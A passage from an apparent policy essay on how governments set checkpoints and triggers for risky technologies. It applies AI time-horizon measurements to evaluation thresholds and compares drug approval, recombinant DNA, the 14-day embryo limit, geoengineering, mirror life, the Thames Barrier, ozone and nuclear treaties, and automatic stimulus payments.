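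The meaning of a doubling in the time horizon is also unclear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike a thermometer, no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps. A doubling of the time horizon describes the length of tasks AI can complete and does not show that AI has become twice as intelligent or dangerous.

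The tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and train models on them. Models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that on real work inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's results are 33 and 41 times longer. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates predicted. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and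 people inside a company know the work better than METR's contractors do, so their times are not quite comparable, but the gap is still too large to ignore. Someone worried about AI running a laboratory should probably use a longer *d* than METR's, but someone worried about AI finding flaws in software should not, because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

### How early to act

A threshold at the danger level would be too late, because people need time to respond. If the danger level is *D*, the threshold should be no higher than

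*D ÷ 2^(T/d)*

Here *T* has to cover the whole period from when a model crosses the danger line to when safeguards are in place, including the review. Suppose people agree that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. A developer tests its models every two months, so a model may cross the line just after a test and go unnoticed for two months. The next evaluation takes half a month; METR says its own usually takes at least one to two weeks. Officials then take a month and a half to decide, and engineers need two months to install safeguards, so *T* is six months. If *d* is four months, the threshold should be 160 ÷ 2^(6/4), or about 57 hours.

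To allow for horizons that are too low by a factor of 2.3, the threshold would have to fall to about 25 hours, which was already above the 16 hours that METR's tests could measure reliably in May 2026. If the developer tested only once a year, *T* would be 16 months and the threshold 10 hours, or about 4 with the allowance for error. This supports the recommendation of Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that governments should monitor AI continuously because yearly assessments may be too slow. (The report is from RAND, and language models drafted most of it under human direction.)

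An early threshold would also catch many harmless models, just as a poor test stops safe pesticides. At a four-month doubling time, models would reach 25 hours nearly eleven months before they reached 160. Faster tests and safeguards prepared in advance would allow a higher threshold without adding danger. A pause in development from the moment of the test would do the same. Models would then advance only during the two months between tests, so the threshold could rise to about 113 hours, provided that rivals paused too. A minimum wait between generations of models would change the other half of the formula by making *d* longer.

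This assumes that *d* stays the same. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that if AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate may rise, though obstacles such as shortages could slow it again. If *d* fell from 4 months to 2.1, a change as large as the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic, growth over six months would be 7.2-fold instead of 2.8-fold, and a threshold of 57 hours would be far too high. Whether such an acceleration would continue is disputed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. A careful rule would base the threshold on the shortest plausible *d* and recalculate it after every test.

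### Where to put the checkpoint

People can check what a technology is able to do, how others are allowed to use it, or what it has done to society. Take an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software:

| Checkpoint on | What people would examine | What they could still prevent | What would be too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the model can break into a test network | Release, theft and careless use inside the company | Its creation, unless they had checked before training |
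| Deployment | Who wants to use it, for what, and with which safeguards | Sales to reckless customers, or wider access after a bad trial | Harm from staff or thieves who already have it |
| Social effects | How many hospitals and banks suffer attacks | Further attacks of the same kind | The attacks already counted |

Further down the table, the evidence gets better but the choices get worse, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. For example, hospital records show what criminals did, which a laboratory test can only predict.

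A checkpoint at public release can also miss important changes. The models that accelerated research at Anthropic were unreleased, so a regulator who examined only products on sale would have missed them. Checkpoints after release can do less if the company has published the model's weights, because it can no longer cut off a customer as it could if the model ran only on its own computers.

Sarma and colleagues would match the evidence to the problem, using capability to guide decisions about safety and security and considering whether a new ability really helps attackers more than defenders. They suggest that governments rethink plans based on slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research. AI may meet the software test soon. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a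 working week, and if the length of tasks AI can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach four weeks in just over seven months. Naam's figures suggest that AI would take longer to reach that length on real projects.

For jobs, Sarma and colleagues would let governments respond to effects they can observe, such as lost work and changes in productivity. A test of what AI can do is a poor guide to which workers employers will dismiss, particularly if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly. A government that acted on the test alone might retrain accountants who would have kept their jobs. Waiting for employment figures is reasonable as long as the damage is gradual and the government can repair it with benefits or training. Waiting is riskier if employers stop hiring beginners, because unemployment among experienced workers may stay low for years while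 the supply of future experts disappears.

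## Gates in medicine, biology and climate engineering

Drug regulators have used gates for longer than almost anyone else. In the United States, a company has to test a new medicine on people in three phases and then persuade the FDA that its benefits outweigh its risks. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives pass rates for 2014 to 2023 and shows that few candidates get through.

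| Step | What the company has to show | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | A few dozen volunteers can take the drug safely, and at what dose | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | The drug shows signs of working in up to a few hundred patients | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | In hundreds or thousands of patients, it does better than a placebo or holds its own against an existing treatment | 55% | 72 |
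| Approval | The whole body of evidence satisfies the regulator | 92% | 67 |

Companies know the FDA's standard and rarely apply with weak results, so the last row makes the agency look more lenient than it is. Companies also make most of the decisions between phases, and they sometimes drop a drug because it would not sell. The FDA can, however, halt a trial it considers unsafe.

The overall pass rate of 6.7% is lower than it used to be. Chancellor (2024) cites an earlier benchmark of 10.4%, and In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* reports a fall from 7.9% in three years. Each pairing of a drug with a disease counts separately in these figures, so a drug that works against one disease and fails against four others appears as one success in five. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, try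 to avoid the biases of phase-by-phase rates by comparing the number of drugs that enter Phase I with the number the FDA approves. IQVIA (2026) found that success rates were holding steady, although development was as slow as at any time in the past decade, and that 75% of small companies' programmes that used AI passed Phase I. Phase I mainly tests safety, so the 75% figure is weak evidence that the drugs work.

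Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly replied that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time Merrell gave up in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Since Congress changed the law in October 1962, companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval and prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

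### Emergency authorisation during COVID-19

In a declared emergency, the FDA may authorise an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its likely benefits outweigh its likely risks and there is no adequate alternative. This standard is much lower than the one for full approval, and the FDA used it in very different ways in 2020.

In March the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, as a treatment for COVID-19. The evidence for it was weak. Larger trials found no benefit, and the FDA withdrew the authorisation in June.

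For vaccines, the FDA published a stricter test in advance. A vaccine had to prevent at least half of cases in a large trial, and the company had to follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose. The White House reportedly resisted the two-month rule, which made authorisation before the November election almost impossible, but the FDA published it anyway. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial of about 43,000 people, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who received the vaccine. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was

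*1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%*

The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, less than five months after the large trial began, and gave it full approval the following August. The trial was at least as large as an ordinary Phase III trial. Companies saved time by overlapping the phases and manufacturing doses before they had results, while governments took on much of the financial risk. The main concession was shorter follow-up before the first public use.

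The same law covered the decisions on hydroxychloroquine and the vaccines, so it cannot explain why the vaccine decision went so much better. A published standard probably helped, because officials could not have given in to pressure without publicly abandoning it. An outside committee also reviewed the vaccines in public, but hydroxychloroquine had no such review.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called *recombinant DNA*. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.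 No law required this, but scientists seem to have complied.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium. They replaced it with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory habits, while high-risk work needed sealed rooms. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous. The participants wanted to keep a few experiments off limits, including those with the most dangerous pathogens.

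In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules for the research it funded. It could withhold grants from laboratories that broke them, and many private companies followed the rules voluntarily. Scientists then tested some of the fears. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. This looks like a gate working well, because officials started with strict conditions and eased them as evidence came in. They could do this safely because the early rules allowed enough research to produce the evidence.

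The people who set the terms also wanted to do the experiments. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the anti-genetic-engineering campaign group GMWatch (2025), complained that the meeting concentrated on "the means, not the ends" and left out human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, because biologists could estimate whether a bacterium would survive in a drain but had no special authority on whether people should alter human genes.

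Outsiders did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 its city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study whether they should go ahead. The panel heard evidence for months and recommended letting the work continue with some extra safeguards. In this case, including outsiders delayed the research but did not end it.

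The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar tried to broaden the discussion. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, they brought together 300 people from six continents in February 2025. Inf'OGM notes that social scientists, artists, journalists and campaign groups took part, but objects that only people the organisers had selected could attend. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement in which critics challenged the democratic legitimacy of any policy the meeting might propose.

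The participants did not agree on a single set of rules. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* counts 27 "entreaties", or appeals, and Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that each needed at least 30 named supporters. An appeal could therefore be published with the support of a tenth of the participants. No funding agency had promised to enforce the results, unlike the NIH after 1975.

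### The 14-day limit on embryo research

After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, people in Britain disagreed about research on spare embryos. Some thought scientists should be free to study them, while others thought any such research was wrong. In 1984, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a compromise that would let scientists study an embryo for up to 14 days. Bristows' *Human embryo research* explains that this limit falls before the *primitive streak* develops. The streak is a band of cells that marks where the body will form, and after it appears an embryo can no longer split into twins.

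Warnock knew that people who disagreed about the moral status of an embryo would not all accept a biological argument for the 14-day limit. She wanted a rule that inspectors could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses each research project, but only Parliament can allow researchers to keep an embryo past 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes first.

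For 26 years the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody knew how to keep an embryo alive that long in a dish. In 2016, two teams grew embryos to about 13 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, says scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it. The limit has therefore restricted research for about ten years, and it is still in British law. That is better evidence for the rule than its survival during the 26 years when nobody could have broken it.

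Pressure to extend the 14-day limit has grown since it began to constrain research. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research and called for public discussion of whether to allow it. The Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended a 28-day limit (BioNews, *Health Council of the Netherlands recommends doubling the 14-day limit*), and the HFEA proposed the same limit for Britain in 2024 (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage and genetic conditions by studying a period that scientists can barely observe. One reason for stopping at 28 days is that tissue from terminated pregnancies can help scientists study later stages.

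The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours extending the limit, adds that the limit discourages even projects that would stop well before it, because researchers struggle to get money and permission for work that comes close. It also says a 2017 poll, a 2022 survey and a 2023 public dialogue found people open to an extension. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been carrying out a four-phase review of the science, the ethics, public views and the policy options. It had planned to publish its final report in mid-2026, according to its *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*.

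An opponent could ask why anyone should trust a 28-day limit if Parliament moves the 14-day limit soon after scientists reach it. A supporter could answer that Parliament chose 14 days as a compromise for its time, and that a public review is the proper way to change it. Both points have some force. An extension would damage the rule less if Parliament explained why it stopped at 28 days, so that people could judge whether the reason still held when scientists reached that limit.

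Scientists can also avoid a limit without breaking it. They can now make structures from stem cells that closely resemble early embryos, and the British limit does not cover these structures because it was written with only embryos in mind.

### The SPICE balloon

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two because the particles they throw into the upper atmosphere reflect sunlight. In 2010 British research councils funded a project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) to study whether people could imitate this. Most of the work took place at desks and in laboratories. The team also wanted to fly a balloon a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up a hose to it to test the equipment. The water would not have affected the climate.

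The research councils would not release the money for the flight until the project had passed a stage-gate review. In June 2011 a panel of atmospheric scientists, engineers, social scientists and an adviser to an environmental group judged the plan against five criteria:

- The test was safe, and the team had identified the main risks.
- It complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team had explained the project's nature and purpose clearly.
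- The team had described how people might later use the technology, and would revise that description as they learned more.
- The team had a way to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

The panel was largely satisfied with the first two and asked for more work on the other three. The main funder then postponed the flight, while campaign groups called for its cancellation. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it. He cited the lack of rules for such research and a patent application that two people connected with the project had filed for similar equipment, which raised the question of whether someone stood to profit. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said the gate "was never cleared", which was reason enough to postpone the flight.

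The panel never refused permission. Because the flight was on hold until the panel approved it, Watson and the funders had time to discover a conflict of interest that no safety test would have revealed. But the gate also held up a harmless experiment because of what might follow from it. When researchers had asked groups of the public, almost everyone would let the flight go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. A panel that considered only the balloon flight would therefore have ignored most people's main concern.

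Britain now has a more detailed gate for this kind of research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, is spending £56.8 million on research into cooling the climate. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* sets out the conditions for outdoor experiments. An experiment's effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and the team may not release toxic materials. The team must consult local people and can't go ahead without enough local support. An independent committee then advises ARIA's chief executive, who makes the decision. ARIA publishes the committee's letter and the reply, including the reasons for any disagreement.

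ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) has recommended funding at least one experiment, a trial that thickens Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater onto it. The recommendation, made in December 2025, was conditional on the team respecting Indigenous rights and continuing to consult local communities. Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, reported that work was under way in northern Canada. Three other experiments were still in the first stage of planning, and none had a confirmed site in the UK.

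A gate that works by withholding public money cannot stop people who do not need that money. In 2022 an American entrepreneur released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico for the start-up Make Sunsets, without consulting any panel. The Mexican government responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban on such experiments.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. *Mirror life* would be an organism made entirely of these reversed molecules, and nobody has made one.

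In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering much of an immune response. The predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either, and most antibiotics would probably fail. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says it would likely be impossible to protect all the affected species and the environment. Several of the 38 had previously hoped to make mirror organisms themselves, which makes their warning more persuasive.

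Under the proposed gate, nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The condition is clear, but no one has the job of deciding whether it has been met, and the governments and institutions that might appoint someone have mostly issued advice.

The advice has been fairly consistent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's biological safety committee reviewed the warning and supported its main findings. *The Biologist*'s "Danger in the mirror" describes an appeal from the 2025 Asilomar meeting with much the same condition, and a recommendation from UNESCO's bioethics committee for a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told *The Biologist* he was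 disappointed by the lack of an immediate moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers want countries to agree on clear red lines, and some charities say they will not fund attempts to make mirror organisms.

Not everyone accepts the details of the warning. Dr Perrin, an immunologist, told the AAI (2025), an association of American immunologists, that the warning should have said more about how the immune system might respond and how many drugs might help. A workshop at the US National Academies noted that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. These objections affect estimates of the danger more than the decision about whether to make the organism. WHO sees few benefits that chemists could not provide by making mirror molecules directly, so society would lose very little by refusing to make the organism, even if the danger turned out to be small.

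A harder question is where to put the gate. Some scientists would stop at the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. It could help make drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. A gate at the organism would protect more useful research, but an ordinary research programme might then be only a few experiments in one laboratory away from a catastrophe. There is time to decide, since WHO thinks the ability to make mirror life is probably at least a decade away, and GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that most experts expect it in one to three decades. If the 14-day limit is a guide, an agreement will be easier to reach before anyone has a project that it would stop.

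### Which gates held

| Gate | What the decision-maker could withhold | Could people have passed it at the time? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The right to sell | Yes | Held for vaccines; gave way for hydroxychloroquine |
| Recombinant DNA | Nothing at first, then NIH grants | Yes | Held for seven months, then the NIH eased it in stages |
| 14-day limit | A licence to do research | Only since about 2016 | Has held so far |
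| SPICE | Public money for the flight | Yes | Stayed shut until the team cancelled |
| Mirror life | Grants from some funders | No | Untested |

Drug approval and the 14-day limit have lasted longest. In both, an official can withhold something applicants need, the default is refusal, and an outsider can check whether someone has broken the rule. Both also permit plenty of work before the gate, so researchers have a reason to cooperate. The 1974 moratorium had no legal force, but it was a request to a small number of laboratories to wait a few months, and they could expect it to end.

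A counterexample suggests that an official's power to refuse matters. In late 2015, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until scientists had solved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created such babies. Almost every scientist who commented condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison, but nobody with the power to stop him had examined his plan beforehand.

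These cases can suggest what to look for, but they cannot show that any one feature made a gate hold. They are famous, and an obscure gate that everyone ignored would be less likely to appear in such a list. Even if all five had held and someone had picked them at random, that would be weak evidence. If 45% of all gates failed, the chance of picking five that held would still be

*0.55⁵ ≈ 5%*

The features also tend to occur together. A government willing to pass a law is usually willing to pay inspectors too, so it is hard to tell whether the law or the inspectors mattered.

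Most of these gates also faced little pressure from foreign rivals. The gate for COVID vaccines faced the most. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before its large trial had begun, and the FDA still waited for evidence on the American vaccines. Russia's head start did not prevent the United States from having its own vaccine four months later, so the FDA lost much less by waiting than it would have if the first country to finish could shut out the rest.

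## Scheduled reviews and automatic triggers

Flood planners can't wait for evidence as the FDA could when it kept a vaccine off the market, because the sea keeps rising while they study it. They need a policy they can change without a pause, and so does a government whose citizens already rely on a new technology. Scheduled reviews and triggers both allow such changes.

### Planning by pathways

Planners usually prepare for the future they think most likely, or look for one fixed plan that would do tolerably well in most futures. Either plan may fail if the world turns out differently. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, propose a method for writing plans that people can revise as they learn, and they name Collingridge among their forerunners. It has eight steps:

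1. Describe the situation and define success in terms that someone can measure.
2. Work out what would happen in several scenarios if nobody did anything new, and note where the results would fall short.
3. List actions that might close the gaps.
4. Test each action in every scenario, drop the ineffective ones and estimate a *sell-by date* for the rest, meaning the time when the action would no longer be enough.
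5. Join the actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one reaches its sell-by date.
6. Choose a few preferred pathways, perhaps two to four, that suit people with different values.
7. Decide what to monitor, which values will act as triggers, and what each trigger will start.
8. Write the plan, separating what to do now, what to do now to keep later options open, and what can wait.

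Officials then carry out the first actions and start monitoring. Each trigger, like a threshold for dangerous AI, has to leave time to respond. For example, a flood wall might stop meeting the safety standard once the sea has risen 50 cm. If the sea rises 1 cm a year and a replacement takes ten years to build, work has to start when the rise reaches 40 cm.

Haasnoot and colleagues draw the pathways like a metro map, with stations where a government can switch from one policy to another. In their example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D would work for the rest of the century in every scenario. B would last only about five years. C would last the century in all but one scenario, in which the government would have to switch again. Whether C is worth the risk depends on how much cheaper it is and what a later switch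 would cost.

They tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. Success meant no floods, a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature. They estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 years and that improvements could add ten. The map also showed a possible lock-in. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise with it, so that water still drains out by gravity, or hold the lake at its present level with much larger pumps. Choosing the pumps would prevent them from raising the lake to store extra water for droughts. A ministry that dealt with floods first and droughts later might buy the pumps before it noticed this problem.

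The trial was a simplified illustration, and its sell-by dates assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady rate. Haasnoot and colleagues also accept that following one plan for decades cannot prove a planning method works unless someone follows a rival plan alongside it. But the dates need only be rough. It is enough for them to know that an action will last about 50 years, give or take ten. A technology that might change completely within two years would leave much less room for error.

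### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier is the best-known part of the defences that protect London from the sea. It has ten steel gates across 520 metres of river, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. The Environment Agency, which runs it, closes the gates when it expects a tide high enough to come over the walls upstream.

The government approved a plan for the whole Thames estuary in 2012. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains that the plan was based on a sea-level rise of 90 cm by 2100 but could be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. Planners chose ten indicators to monitor. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* lists the condition of the defences, the number of homes and the area of wildlife habitat among the things officials now check every five years. Officials also follow the latest sea-level projections and update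 the whole plan every ten years.

The plan fixes how high each wall must eventually be but lets the deadline move. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* says that if the sea rises faster than expected, the deadlines may come forward while the heights stay the same. Engineers can therefore design a wall without knowing exactly when London will need it.

The agency expects that by about 2070 the barrier will no longer give the required protection against storm tides. It could also wear out sooner from overuse. Brand and Haigh report in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that the agency has to keep closures to an average of 50 a year or fewer so that engineers have time for maintenance. With higher walls upstream, the agency could let more high tides through and close the barrier less often.

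Brand and Haigh ran many simulations of future closures, accounting for storms, tidal cycles, forecasting errors and sea level rise. Partly because of their results, the Environment Agency brought forward the first raising of the upstream walls. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the new deadline as 2050 instead of 2065. The agency also set an earlier deadline, 2040 instead of 2050, for choosing how to replace or upgrade the barrier.

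The second change shows how to work backwards from a limit:

*decision date = date of the limit − time needed to act*

The limit is still 2070, but the agency moved its deadline for deciding from 2050 to 2040. Detailed design, approval and construction could take 30 years, and the earlier date had allowed only 20.

The limit may now be moving as well. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Officials have been closing it more often than they expected. A new one could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion.

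| New defences needed by | Decision date if they take 20 years | Decision date if they take 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 2030 | 2020 |

If the most pessimistic version is right, the decision was due six years ago. The agency plans to reassess all the options by 2030, which would be just in time if the limit is 2060. The Greenwich Wire also reported that closures might reach 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The agency intends to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, which would avoid some closures but increase flood risk in parts of west London.

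Putting off a £20 billion bill by ten years is worth nearly £6 billion at 3.5% a year, the rate the British Treasury normally uses to compare present and future costs, and the agency would learn more about the sea in the meantime. But four of its seven options have very similar costs and benefits, so it would lose little by picking the wrong one of those four today. Until it chooses, it needs rights to land for all of them, in an estuary where land is scarce. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke, quoted in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, would prefer a decision before 2040, partly because the first barrier took 31 years from the flood that prompted it.

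It is also hard to choose a trigger that reacts quickly but not to every bad winter. The agency closed the barrier 50 times in 2013–14, when tidal surges coincided with heavy rain. Carbon Brief describes the 50-closure limit as an average, so that winter did not breach it. Using an average prevents false alarms but delays the response when closures are rising steadily. Monitoring every five years leaves a further gap. The update history of the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) shows that the agency published a summary of its fifteen-year review in August 2026. The next full update of the plan is not due until the 2030s. The limit may have moved by a decade or more, which seems a good reason to bring that update forward.

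### Two treaties with regular reviews

The Environment Agency can change its own deadlines, but countries that sign a treaty usually have to agree on a change and then each ratify it, which can take years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 let governments avoid this delay for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. That would not have been enough to save the ozone layer. But the protocol also required panels of experts to assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. After each assessment, the parties can tighten the timetable for any chemical already on the treaty's list.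 If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. These changes, called *adjustments*, normally bind every party six months after the official notice, including those that voted against them, without ratification.

In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. Two years later they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it. In 2016, for example, governments added hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

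The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to their policies. Monitoring has helped to detect violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2013, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again.

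Members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, also meet every five years to review how well everyone has kept their promises under the treaty. Most members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate towards disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology.

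Only four of the ten Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences between 1975 and 2022 produced an agreed final document reviewing the treaty. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the text because it referred to the Ukrainian nuclear power station that Russian troops had occupied. Members had more to disagree about before the conference planned for spring 2026, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February 2026.

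Agreement at a conference has not guaranteed action either. In 2000 the members adopted thirteen steps towards disarmament, including preserving and strengthening a treaty that limited missile defences, but the United States left that treaty two years later.

The difference lies more in what a vote can achieve than in the voting rules. Both the ozone parties and the NPT conferences may decide by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, though by custom the NPT conferences do not, and the ozone parties have generally reached consensus. A majority of the ozone parties can set a binding date for a listed chemical, but if a majority at an NPT conference outvoted Russia, Russia would have no new legal duty to give up its warheads. Changing the NPT requires the consent of all five nuclear powers.

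The governments that had to make sacrifices also had different interests in the two cases. A few large companies produced most CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes. Rich countries set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. A stricter timetable cost most governments little and could even help their manufacturers. By contrast, nuclear powers cannot buy a substitute for their deterrent, and each has a reason to let the others disarm first. Scientists could also measure ozone and calculate how much an earlier ban would help, but there is no way to measure how much disarmament is enough to keep a promise.

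The 1995 NPT conference did have to decide whether to extend the treaty, because its original 25-year term was ending. The members extended it indefinitely, and countries without nuclear weapons won a package of commitments there. But those countries also gave up the threat of letting the treaty expire, which had been one of their few means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. Since then, the NPT has stayed in force whether or not a conference agrees on anything. This protects the treaty from a single bad meeting, but it also lets a government block a final document with little consequence for itself.

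### Payments that start automatically

Governments also disagree about how to respond to a recession, and by the time they agree, many people may have been out of work for months. In "Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals" (2019), Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposed sending money to households as soon as unemployment rises by a set amount. The first round of payments, worth 0.7% of national income in total, would go out when the average unemployment rate over the past three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest such average in the previous year. Whether payments continue in later years would depend on how unemployment changes.

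Sahm chose the level because it had identified past American recessions early and had rarely given a false signal. It seems to have given one in July 2024. The three-month average unemployment rate had risen 0.53 points, from a low of 3.60% to 4.13%, but no recession followed. Part of the increase came from immigrants and others who had started looking for work, while employers were still adding jobs. If Congress had adopted her proposal, the government would have paid out about $200 billion that summer. The money would have gone to households, so it would not have been wasted like money spent on an unnecessary dam, but it might have raised inflation, which had only recently come down.

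Some proposals about AI use the same idea. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (2025) grouped possible policies by how severe the disruption became, with help for displaced workers and taxes on AI use among those for more serious cases. In 2026 OpenAI suggested a package of temporary support that would start when measures of displacement passed preset levels and phase out as conditions improved. These proposals would let people who disagree about the future of work agree on a policy now. Someone who expects few job losses can accept an expensive program because she doubts it will ever be triggered.

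That agreement would not last if nobody could tell whether AI had caused the losses. An employer might dismiss 100 translators because software can do their work, customers are spending less, or a rival abroad is cheaper, and often all three reasons apply. Interest rates in the United States began rising sharply in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so either higher rates or AI could have caused a fall in hiring since then.

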